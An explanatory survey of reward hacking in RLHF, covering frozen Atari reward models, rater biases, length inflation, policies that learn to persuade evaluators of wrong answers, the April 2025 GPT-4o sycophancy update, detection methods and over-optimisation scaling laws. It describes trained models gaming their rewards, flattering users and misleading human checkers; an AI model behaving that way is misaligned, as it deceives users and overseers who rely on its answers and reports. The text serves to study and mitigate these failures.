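A reward model's scores for unfamiliar outputs can be too high or too low, but training reinforces the highest-scoring outputs, so it favours overrated ones. If a hundred answers are equally good and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring answer is overrated by about 2.5 points on average.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) isolated this problem by training agents on nine games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). Each agent first imitated an expert's recorded play. It then practised for 50 million steps on rewards from a reward model that kept learning from new comparisons, 6,800 in all. In most runs, a program made the comparisons by checking which clip had the higher true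 reward, so the reward model had no rater biases to copy.

The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with continuing feedback in any game, even though a finished reward model should make a game easier to learn. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents trained with continuing feedback had averaged about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 points. In these games, the reward predicted by the frozen model rose dramatically while the true score collapsed. The published curves show only one run per game, but predicted reward and true score diverge so much that chance is an unlikely explanation.

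McKinney and colleagues also found that frozen reward models could fail to train a second policy. The Atari curves show that the new agents scored well on the learned reward, so the optimisation had worked and the reward was at fault.

In all three games, an agent has to explore for a long time to score. Clips from Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye often contain no points, and comparing two such clips gives the reward model little information. Comparisons also don't show how large a reward is, since a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. The learned rewards matched the true ones better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and Ibarz and colleagues conclude that agents could exploit rewards given at the wrong moment. For example, if the model gives reward for approaching a key as well as for picking it up, an agent could collect more reward by approaching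 the key again and again. Christiano and colleagues had suggested that this kind of early reward helped their robots learn faster.

Fresh comparisons fix this kind of error, as they did for the Pong agent that did not score. Once the agent uses an exploit often, clips showing it enter the comparisons and lose. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent hacking only with frozen reward models. With continuing feedback, the predicted reward sometimes rose while the score fell, especially when the labels were noisy, but the drop was temporary. However, most of these corrections came from a program with access to the true reward, so exploits could not mislead it as they can mislead human raters.

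### Biases copied from raters

Some of the Atari reward models trained on people's comparisons failed in a different way, because the rater's preferences didn't match the game's scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. The reward models had learned what the rater preferred, so more comparisons from the same rater would have reinforced the mistake. Random labelling errors, at a rate of 5% to 10%, made the problem worse in Montezuma's Revenge but mattered little in most games.

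Bias can also come from limits on what the rater can see. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hold its gripper in front of the object from the camera's point of view, which looked like a grasp on screen. Raters watching a flat image could not judge the distance between the gripper and the object, so more comparisons from the same view would not have fixed the problem. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

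The summarisers in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* exploited a shortcut that labelers took. Labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. Because a copied sentence is almost always accurate, some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. After 60,000 comparisons, the policies had become what the researchers call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant opening material.

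Labelers significantly preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the output of a trivial program that copies the first three sentences of the article. The researchers call it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same pool of raters that trained it. A high win rate with those raters shows that the policy satisfies them, as it was trained to do, but not whether their judgments capture what matters. The researchers published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

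### Length

The best-measured bias is a preference for long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on three sets of preferences. To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token length bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin, where any gain must come from something other than length.

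They also ran PPO with no reward model at all. The reward in these runs depended only on how close an answer came to a target length:

r(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |,

where L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for dialogue. The last two columns of the table show how often language-model judges preferred each trained policy to its starting point.

| Preferences | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins with learned reward | Wins with length-only reward |
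|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: human comparisons of answers to open questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange: upvotes on technical answers | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue: preferences generated by a language model | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On all three sets, a formula that ignores the answer's content did about as well as a trained reward model. The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because few WebGPT answers had the same length before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was still small, at 15%.

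These reward models amplified a bias in their training data. The preferences favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was just 61.5%. When the researchers balanced the training pairs by length, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Most of what this reward model had learned about quality therefore seems to have been length. The policy then exploited the amplified bias, so length bias comes partly from the raters and partly from the reward model.

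### Answers that convince without being right

Copied sentences and padding are easy to spot. An exploit that fools the human rater is more worrying, because the people checking the policy would miss it too. Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks where they could check answers automatically.

In the first task, a policy answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the second, a policy wrote programs for contest problems, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. People evaluated the policies' outputs for 250 questions per task, before and after training. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

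| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

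Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Evaluators spent slightly more time on the programs after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one case, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original policy's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator recognized only the original policy's program as wrong.

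In the programming experiment, the researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The rule's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. The rule therefore imitates a hurried evaluator fairly well, but the result provides little evidence about reward models trained on comparisons.

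The question-answering result does involve learned rewards, but it has been seriously challenged. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument to be scored. Without the passage, they could reward plausibility but not truth. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, which, according to GPT-4o, lacked the information needed to answer in 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues trained policies with this code, the policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

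The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both networks the full passage, switching to a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer grew at the expense of correctness. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but the hacking did not return. The missing text explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly, but the older language model or the lack of reasoning must also have contributed to the hacking. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment. About 30% of the programming prompts were also cut short, though the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that experiment.

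In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a second version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage on purpose. They argue that real raters have no time to check every answer against a long text, and that many developers who lack computing power also cut their inputs short. This reasonably describes some supervision, but their paper did not mention the choice and presented the set-up as standard practice.

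The dispute narrows the experiment's finding to the claim that a policy learns to be persuasive when it can't find the right answer and is trained against a judge that can't check it. It is still unknown how often ordinary RLHF creates those conditions, but they are most likely on tasks that are at the edge of the policy's ability and that a rater can't verify in the time allowed. The original paper supports this reading with another result. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

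### Reward signals that combine badly

Developers of commercial models train on several rewards, usually combined in a weighted sum. Each reward can be sensible by itself while the sum ranks answers wrongly. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a poor business plan. A reward model for overall quality gives a frank reply 3 points and a flattering one 2. A second signal, based on how pleased users are, gives the frank reply 1 point and the flattering one 4. With weights of 90% and 10%, the frank reply wins by 2.8 to 2.2. With weights of 70% and 30%, the flattering reply wins by 2.6 to 2.4. The flattering reply wins whenever the second signal has more than a quarter of the weight.

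Something like this happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update, which reached all users on 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

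The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

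The new signal consisted of ratings, not comparisons. A user who presses thumbs-up has seen only one reply, with no franker alternative, and is in the middle of a conversation about their own life. A paid labeler who compares two replies to a stranger's question has less reason to enjoy the flattery. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish feedback from users from feedback from annotators, and they regard the danger from user feedback as already demonstrated. The case is therefore weak evidence against reward models trained on comparisons. OpenAI does not specify whether the primary signal was such a model, but if it was, that model was the part of the system that worked.

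OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences, so it partly repeated the signal used in training.
- Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone.

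The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and launched the update. Two days after the rollout finished, it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

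This explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company published neither the weights nor any test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the thumbs signal. There is better controlled evidence that one reward can limit how much a policy exploits another. When Wu and colleagues removed one of their three reward models, the policy exploited the other two.

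The GPT-4o case also overlaps with rater bias, since the thumbs signal measured people's liking for agreement. The remedy differs, though, because a developer could have kept the biased signal and given it less influence. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### When raters really do prefer the long answer

The definition of reward hacking is hardest to apply when raters like the policy's answers. Suppose a policy learns to write long answers, raters prefer them, and the reward model accurately reflects this preference. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate goal, because a longer answer can be more informative. If every such answer counted as a hack, the term would only express an objection to style.

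A policy that earns reward by writing longer responses has succeeded if raters would still prefer those responses knowing what the extra words contained. For example, a rater may prefer a long letter to a landlord because it adds the relevant deadline and the address of the housing office. Checking those details would only strengthen the preference. If the letter instead seems thorough because it makes the same demand three times, the rater would probably reverse the choice after a careful second reading, and the policy has gained reward by exploiting the first impression.

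The WebGPT runs suggest that both can happen in the same answer. Some of the added length was useful. The policy trained only to reach a target length averaged 118 tokens per answer and beat the starting policy 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Training had therefore changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty pushed the policy towards more descriptive text, because repetitive filler would have moved it too far from the starting policy.

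Standard PPO produced 230 tokens per answer. A variant that rescaled the rewards during training produced 128, and judges rated the two almost equally, with the shorter answers winning 49% of the time. The judges may favour long answers, so this comparison may understate the quality of the shorter ones. By this measure, about 100 of the 230 tokens increased the proxy reward without improving the answer.

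It is therefore better to apply the term "reward hacking" to a gain in reward than to a whole answer. An answer can be better than the one it replaced and still get part of its score from padding. Under the stricter definition, the padded answer would count as a hack only if it was worse overall than what the policy wrote before training.

Even a well-informed labeler can misjudge how long an answer should be. Labelers are paid to read both answers to the end, while a user with a simple question loses time on every extra paragraph. Labelers can therefore sincerely prefer an answer that is too long for the user. More careful labeling would not fix this, but it might help to ask labelers to judge as a busy user would.

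### Detecting exploitation

An exploit and an excellent answer can get the same score from a reward model, so a detector needs information that the score lacks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for this information inside the reward model. They train one policy, the hacker, to raise the score of a frozen reward model in any way it can. A small second network, the auditor, uses the reward model's internal representation of each answer to estimate the probability that the answer is genuinely good. The hacker also earns reward for deceiving the auditor, so both improve.

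The researchers tested the auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards.

| Method | Average score, genuine answers | Average score, exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's final score hardly separates the two groups, but its internal representation contains enough information to separate them. In a separate evaluation covering sycophancy, padding and programs that cheat on their tests, the auditor scored a genuine answer above an exploit about 82% of the time.

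The auditor can also correct the reward during training by multiplying each score by the auditor's probability that the answer is genuine, raised to a power, usually 2. At the average probabilities in the table, a genuine answer keeps 0.89², or 79%, of its reward, and an exploit keeps 0.21², or 4%. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, this reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 67.6% under ordinary PPO to 36.4%, close to the 34.1% before reinforcement learning. Average length fell from 341 tokens to 157. The share of programs that cheated fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, still far above the initial 3.8%.

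This method is suited to catching errors on unfamiliar outputs. The hacker finds answers that the reward model overrates, and the auditor learns how their internal representations differ from those of answers people preferred. The method is much weaker against biases copied from raters, because its examples of genuine answers are the raters' choices. Where an independent measure of quality exists, the researchers use it to remove some bad examples, but they acknowledge that failures caused by the preference data may need other remedies. An auditor trained on raters' choices from the misleading camera angle would probably have classed the fake grasp as genuine. The auditor would also miss a bad combination of signals, because it examines one reward model and has no information about the weight a developer gives each signal.

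A second method by the same group, *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), starts from the finished policy. It compares answers from before and after training, infers what reward would explain the change, and breaks that reward down into features such as restating a point or adding needless caveats. It scored 0.86 to 0.91 at distinguishing exploits from other answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. Because it needs no access to the reward used in training, it could in principle expose an exploit from any source, including a badly weighted sum. However, it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit, so someone must already have noticed the problem.

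Both methods learned from exploits that the researchers had provoked or already knew about, so their results may not carry over to exploits that arise unnoticed. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had been almost perfect (0.993 on the same scale) at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on the wrong programs from their own policy, which had not been deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

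## How far a policy can be optimised against one reward model

Training against a flawed reward model usually makes a policy better at first and worse later. Over-optimisation is training past this turning point, after which the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward does not. Developers normally have only the proxy reward during training, and its curve doesn't show when the policy has passed the turning point.

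*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports an early test with human raters. OpenAI's researchers trained several policies against the same reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how far each policy moved from the supervised model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with ones written by Reddit users. The summaries improved with a little optimisation, but as optimisation increased, labelers' approval fell behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped. In the most heavily optimised policies, labelers tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

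This is the most direct evidence for the rise and fall, because people judged the results at each level of optimisation, but it covers only one task and one early reward model. When the researchers used ROUGE, a simple measure of word overlap, instead of a reward model to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

### Why reward follows the square root of KL divergence

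Bai and colleagues found that, in the rising part of the curve, the gain in a policy's average score was roughly proportional to the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain required about four times the KL divergence.

The pattern follows from how KL divergence and reward respond to small changes in the policy. Suppose a policy answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time. Raising this to 55% produces a KL divergence of 0.005, and raising it to 60% produces 0.020. Doubling the change quadruples the KL divergence because KL divergence is zero at the starting policy and cannot be negative, so its curve starts out flat. If "yes" earns 1 point and "no" earns 0, the same two changes raise the average reward by 0.05 and 0.10, in proportion to the size of the change. Bai and colleagues infer from the good fit that most of their training stayed in this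 range of small changes. They suggest that training in this range mainly makes some of a policy's existing behaviour more common.

A policy's scores from the reward model it trained against may overstate its improvement. To check this without paying for more human judgments, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained policies against one model and used the other only to score the results. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the second gave lower scores than the first. Larger reward models were more robust to this problem. A developer can use the same check to decide when to stop training, but it will miss errors that both models share, and there are probably many of these because both models learned from the same raters' choices.

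A policy can also be over-optimised for one goal and under-optimised for another. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside the usual range. No single stopping point would have suited both goals, so the researchers trained on a larger share of prompts that called for helpfulness.

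### A large reward model in place of people

To measure the whole curve, Gao and colleagues needed far more judgments than people could supply, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This model labelled the training data for smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and its scores served as the gold reward. The researchers then optimised policies against the proxies, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

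Two formulas describe how much gold reward a policy gains. They use d, the square root of the KL divergence:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The logarithm is natural. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method and reward model. Broadly, α describes how fast gold reward rises, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 16 answers gives about 1.8.

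Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β).

Gold reward is back at its starting level at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with height β · e^(α/β − 1).

It returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β), which is e times the distance of the peak.

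The example in the table uses α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| KL divergence | d | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | negative | 1.48 (peak) |
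| 403 | 20.1 | negative | 0 |

In this example, best-of-n peaks when the reward model chooses among about 1,400 answers, and all the gain is gone at about 200 billion. Nobody samples that many, which limits how far best-of-n can optimise against the reward model in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because a longer run moves the policy further.

The peak for reinforcement learning is also very sensitive to β. Reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 403 and doubles its height to 3.0. The same reduction raises the best-of-n peak only from 1.25 to 1.67. A small improvement in a reward model could therefore allow much more reinforcement learning, provided the formula still holds at such large KL divergences.

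Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying different shapes. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. The researchers found no good formula for the proxy reward, so a developer cannot tell from the proxy score where a policy is on the gold curve.

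The curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, a small reward model ranked "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it ranked a sentence about tornadoes highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it ranked a sentence about potholes highest, and the gold reward model scored that answer at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold reward model therefore also makes mistakes, and the experiment measures the difference between two reward models rather than between a reward model and people.

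### What moves the peak

Larger reward models over-optimised less. With the policy and the data held fixed, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every size, so the whole benefit of size came from the lower β, which slowed the decline in true reward.

Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, even though a more capable policy could plausibly find a reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Results from only two sizes are weak evidence about much larger policies. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold if systems become able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which the policies they tested could not do.

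Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, about ten times as much according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*. Changes to a policy that are unrelated to reward also add to its KL divergence, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also found that, at equal reward scores, people rated summaries from the two methods about the same. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that over-optimisation recurs across methods, including DPO, and across model sizes.

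The KL penalty did not change the gold reward that policies had at a given KL divergence. A heavier penalty made a policy settle at a lower KL divergence, much as stopping training early would. It also raised the proxy reward at each KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The formula also gives an estimate of what fresh reward models are worth. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the final gold reward rises by

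β · d · log k.

In the example above, covering the distance of 7.4 in four rounds would raise gold reward from 1.5 to 3.5. This assumes that each new reward model works as well in its round as the first model did in the first round, which should get harder to achieve as answers improve. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption.

### Selection on noise

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The simplest way this happens needs no bias and no unfamiliar answers. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus an independent random error Z, and both average zero. An answer can score highly because it is good or because its error happens to be large, and picking high scores selects for both. If X and Z follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score s is

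s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the reward model's errors vary as much as true quality does, an answer's gold reward is on average half its proxy score. An answer that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3, so the gap between proxy and gold grows from 1 point to 3. But the expected gold reward still rises with the score, so a developer would always do better to pick the higher-scoring answer. Selection on noise can therefore explain why a policy's gold reward falls short of its proxy reward, but not why the gold reward declines with further optimisation.

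Gold reward fell in the experiments, so one of the assumptions must be false. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They associate this effect with β, and selection on noise with how far α is below the slope of the proxy reward. If this interpretation is right, collecting new comparisons between rounds reduces the decline but not the noise.

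Gold reward could also rise and then fall back because of how the errors are distributed, even if they were unrelated to the kind of answer. If very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, nearly all of the highest scores come from errors, and the answers with those scores are no better than average.

### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They consider a policy with a KL budget K, the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, and a dataset of M comparisons. Apart from constants, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows as

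√min(K, log M).

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. The policy leaves some of the information in the data unused if K is well below log M, and moves further than the data supports if K is well above it.

The proof uses a simplified world. Every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards. No policy can then gain more than

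σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

One half of the proof concerns the KL budget. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Take f to be a positive number t times the amount by which the chosen answer's reward exceeds the mean. Under the starting policy that excess is normally distributed, which gives

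t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The other half concerns the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of these suit a new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about the rest, so choosing any other answer earns only the average reward. The policy therefore cannot beat the best of the answers it has data on. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which leads to the logarithm in the formula.

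A policy can also come close to this limit. Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and rank them all by comparing every pair, which needs at most M comparisons. The policy draws about e^K suitable answers from this set at random and gives the highest-ranked one. For large K and M, this achieves at least 71% of the maximum gain.

The theorem puts an upper limit on gold reward but does not predict that it will fall with further optimisation. The proxy in the proof is the best estimate of each answer's reward that the data allow, so optimising a policy further against it does not reduce gold reward. Real reward models, however, can extrapolate badly to answers nobody has compared.

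### A test with 600 to 300,000 comparisons

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each proxy then chose among n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any n.

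Curves of the form a + b · f(M) were fitted to the peaks of ten reward models. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern also held for the larger proxies and when random rater errors reversed about a third of the labels.

If the rule is right, extra comparisons soon add very little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the labelling work by 500 but raises √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55, or by 40%. The measured gain need not rise by 40%, because the fitted curves include the constant a. Doubling from 600 to 1,200 comparisons adds 0.13b to the gain, while doubling from 300,000 to 600,000 adds 0.10b and takes 500 times as many new comparisons. Doubling √(log M) from its value at 300,000 would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

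*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports similar results with human raters. Each doubling of the data, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points.

The form of the rule is less certain than the diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two curves are hard to tell apart within the tested range but give different forecasts beyond it. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand, so the gain may come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons.

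The raters were simulated, and the researchers trained no policies. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. Reinforcement learning uses KL divergence much less efficiently, so a limit of log M, about 12.6 for M = 300,000 comparisons, should not serve as a stopping rule for PPO. Finding the best n also required the gold reward, which a developer does not have.

### KL penalties and rare, enormous errors

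Projects have used KL penalties of very different strengths. Bai and colleagues set β, the penalty's weight, to 0.001, so that a KL divergence of 100 lowered the reward by only 0.1 points, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. *DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty for training long chains of reasoning, where a policy has to move far from its starting point. In that training, a rule checks the final answer, so the policy has no learned reward to exploit.

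A weak KL penalty can fail to stop gold reward from falling when a policy is trained on a learned reward. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a policy with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and measured gold reward with a larger public reward model. With β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed. With β = 0.01, it still declined after peaking at a KL divergence of about 100, while the proxy reward kept rising.

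*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that no KL penalty is safe if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the chance that an answer is overrated by at least c points is 1/c². One answer in a million is then overrated by at least 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. One answer in a trillion is overrated by at least a million points. Giving such answers 0.1% of the time raises the average by at least 1,000 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.02.

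The policy can thus gain unlimited proxy reward for almost no penalty, and people would hardly notice because at least 99% of its answers are unchanged. Increasing β does not prevent this, since the policy can always move to rarer and larger errors. The policy gains little this way if the errors are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is 1 point, the most overrated answer in a million is scored about 5 points too high, and giving such answers 1% of the time adds only 0.05 points.

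How much this matters depends on how large a reward model's errors get. Capping the scores would rule out the extreme case. A policy also learns only from answers it samples, so it might never encounter an answer that it produces once in a trillion samples.

### Ensembles

If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can expose an overrated answer. Suppose three models score one answer 8, 5 and 2, and another 5, 5 and 4. The first has the higher average, but a developer who goes by the lowest score would choose the second. Another option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. Coste and colleagues (2024) tested both rules in the set-up of Gao and colleagues and found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that policies still exploited features that every member of the ensemble wrongly rewarded. The members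 are likely to share biases copied from raters, since they all learn from the same raters.

Ono and colleagues used three reward models to test the penalty for disagreement, making each smaller than usual to keep the total size the same. The table shows how often a gold judge preferred a policy's answers to human-written references. For policies with up to 1.5 billion parameters on summaries, the judge was a public reward model. For larger policies, it was GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. SignCert-PO is their own method.

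| Task and policy size | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Ensemble of three | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1 billion | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, 1.5 billion | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, 2.8 billion | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
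| Instructions, 3 billion | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on every summary task and better on both instruction tasks. On instructions, ordinary training left the policies worse than they started, while training with the ensemble left them about where they started. The small size of the ensemble's members may explain part of the poor result on summaries, but larger members did not help the 1-billion-parameter policy. Several of the ensemble figures come from single runs.

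### Two methods from 2026

SignCert-PO gets its warning signal from a single reward model. The model does the most harm when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the average for its prompt, because the update then changes the answer's probability in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues therefore calculate how much the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to change to move an answer to the other side. This distance is

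Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where A is the answer's score minus the average, h the network's internal representation of the answer, and h̄ the average representation for the prompt. The method multiplies the answer's effect on the policy by 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.5, an answer with Δ = 2 keeps 75% of its effect. One with Δ = 0.4 gets a weight of −25%, so the update pushes it slightly the other way.

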